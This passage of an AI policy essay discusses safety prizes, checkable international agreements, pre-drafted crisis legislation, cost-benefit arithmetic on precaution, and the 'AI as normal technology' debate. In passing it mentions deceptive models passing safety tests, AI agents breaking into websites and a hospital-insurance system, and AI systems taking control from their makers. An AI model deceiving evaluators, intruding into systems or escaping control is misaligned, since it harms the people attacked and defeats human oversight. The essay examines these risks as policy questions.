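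A similar prize would be hard to design for alignment, because nobody can yet specify a test that a deceptive model couldn't pass. It would suit defences whose success is easier to measure, such as repairing software in hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's global affairs chief, endorses a California bill that would require such screening. A company that sells AI gives up nothing by supporting safeguards for DNA manufacturers, but those safeguards would help no matter who designed the pathogen.

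These defences are cheap compared with the spending Jones estimates is justified, but a sudden large budget would tempt companies to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

### Agreements that rivals can check

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles, and each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The treaty stayed in force for almost three decades after the Soviet Union dissolved. It ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

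An AI agreement would be harder to check than a missile treaty, because inspectors can count missiles and chips but not improvements in algorithms. Countries might find it easier to start with emergency cooperation. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that Chinese and Western scientists put emergency preparedness agreements first among their joint recommendations. Countries could agree to notify each other of dangerous incidents without giving up any advantage in capability.

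The signs from 2026 conflict. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) presents the major powers as beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers, while Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an American official emphasising adoption and economic growth. Both could be right, because governments can agree that a danger exists and still refuse inspections.

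### Laws drafted before the crisis

For a short time after a focusing event, governments can pass laws that were impossible before. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that the content of crisis legislation depends almost entirely on proposals already written and people whom legislators already trust. For example, Congress passed the US Emergency Banking Act of 1933 in a single day, five days after Franklin Roosevelt took office, and the act drew on plans that officials had prepared under his predecessor.

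Preparation doesn't guarantee a good result. *You, Yes You, Need a February 2020 Checklist for AI Policy*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, observes that after the 11 September 2001 attacks the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law, but also chose a familiar enemy, Iraq. The memo advises every AI policy organisation to write detailed plans for the one to three crises it thinks most likely and to update them twice a year.

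A draft doesn't need public attention while it waits, but it can go out of date, and it may fit the wrong crisis. Chatham House recommends that international plans come in separable parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit, and include a way to make amendments. Another easy check would be to test every draft against past incidents. The Kill Switch Act would probably fail on the Hugging Face breach, and few existing laws would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI now supports a duty to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems a model has broken into, which would have covered the Medicare breach.

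Some governments also lack emergency powers. TIME reported that a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that ministers could not compel AI companies to share information or restrict public access to a model during a disaster. If ministers obtained these powers in advance, they could also accept limits on them, such as a time limit and court review, which are much harder to negotiate once a crisis has started.

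Governments without prepared rules may still intervene, but they improvise. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Lawfare warned that a government without expertise would have to choose between a crackdown and acceptance at the next jump in capabilities.

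The timing of the next opportunity is unclear. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted it would come right after the 2026 midterms, before the presidential primaries. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the old Congress ended. In January he joins the House Democratic leadership, which will help decide what the new Congress votes on.

### Where precaution is worth its cost

Wiener thinks precaution is most justified where people can't learn from experience, and a simple example shows why.

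Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is harmful. If it is, it will do $500 billion of damage over ten years. A rule that prevents the damage costs $3 billion a year. If the damage would appear steadily, at $50 billion a year, the best policy is to wait a year and see whether any appears. The expected cost of waiting is $7.7 billion: $5 billion for damage in the first year and $2.7 billion for the 10 percent chance of needing nine years of regulation. Regulating from the start would cost $30 billion over the ten years.

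Now suppose that the $500 billion in damage would happen all at once, without warning, and was equally likely in any of the ten years. Regulators would learn nothing by waiting. Each year without the rule would save $3 billion but add $5 billion of expected damage, so the best policy is to regulate from the start. This is the opposite of the best policy in the other case, even though the uncertainty and the expected damage are the same.

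Society can learn from some AI failures but not others. When agents break into websites, they leave evidence, and developers can improve their controls afterwards. If a system took permanent control, nobody would be able to use the lesson. Early accidents may still teach something about later ones, but people can easily learn the wrong lesson from a near miss.

Wiener also warns that a precaution can create a new danger, possibly a catastrophic one. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths in the following year. Similarly, a kill switch for AI could become a target for hackers, or using it could shut down hospitals that rely on the system.

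Policies chosen in fear are especially likely to have side effects that nobody has checked. A debate under *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, another LessWrong post, concerns a rule that would restrict the release of models but not their training. One side thinks the rule would leave the strongest models out of public sight, while the other thinks it would reduce revenue and therefore investment in stronger models. Both effects are plausible, and legislators would have to decide which was larger before voting.

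Wiener's slides for an OECD conference recommend looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce several risks at once. DNA screening is one, because it guards against terrorists whether or not they use AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* applies a similar test to Europe and identifies twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios for AI, which range from market consolidation to an arms race.

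### Established companies and lost benefits

Regulation can protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June specified the pre-emption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors on which the rest of the framework depends. If Congress enacted pre-emption before settling those details, the state laws would lose force immediately, and their replacement might never work.

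Legislators can avoid this by letting state laws lapse only once the federal rules are in force. They can also limit the heaviest duties to the largest companies, as the state laws do, which spares start-ups the cost of those duties. A licensing system could still favour developers that already have a licence, and no threshold removes that advantage entirely.

Slowing AI would also lead to more deaths if it delayed cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, about 8 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the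 threshold would be about 0.37 points.

These reductions are small compared with the risks that many AI researchers report, but nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve them. It might if researchers spent the year testing models, but it could increase the risk if less careful developers caught up. The objection is therefore strong against delay for its own sake, but weak against incident reporting, liability or defensive research, which need not slow the useful products much.

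### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI needs exceptional treatment. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to spread. They favour preparing society to limit harm and recover from it (resilience) over having governments limit who can have powerful AI (nonproliferation).

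Their case against nonproliferation is partly practical. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep others out. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone, just as worms spread widely when most computers ran Windows. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds a historical argument. The US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years and are now a standard tool for defenders.

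Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the estimates behind calculations like Jones's. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but nobody has comparable data for AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their argument is a good reason not to base a licensing law on somebody's estimate of a 10 percent risk, but a less convincing reason to do nothing, since a government that leaves AI alone is also relying on a guess about the risk.

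Governments also neglect resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that investment has been low, and blame a federal government in which many bodies have to cooperate and many can block action. Presidents are tempted to restrict a few companies instead, because that takes only one decision. Voters who don't reward preparedness make the problem worse, so hospitals and power grids need the long-term budgets described above at least as much as AI regulators do.

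The main disagreement is about whether AI's failures will be small enough to learn from. Resilience works against hackers and many terrorists, because a society can survive an attack and strengthen its defences. It works less well against a system that could act against its makers faster than they could respond. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply, describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can control those steps now. Such controls are worth having, but they have to be in place before the attack.

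The two camps agree on more than this suggests. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect very rapid change. They all support compulsory transparency, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they agree that a secret, rapid rise in AI capabilities would be dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their framework would have failed if, within a decade, companies built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can do.

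An if-then rule suits that concession. Governments could treat AI as a normal technology for now and agree in advance on stricter measures if automated research reached a set threshold. The rule would work for most decisions, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Narayanan and Kapoor see open models as a source of resilience, but acknowledge that such models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. By Wiener's test, governments should be more cautious about the release of the most capable weights than about decisions they can reverse.

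Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed doesn't show that this has happened, since people still direct the research. It does suggest that governments should set the tripwire soon, because Anthropic chose both its own threshold and the consequences of crossing it.
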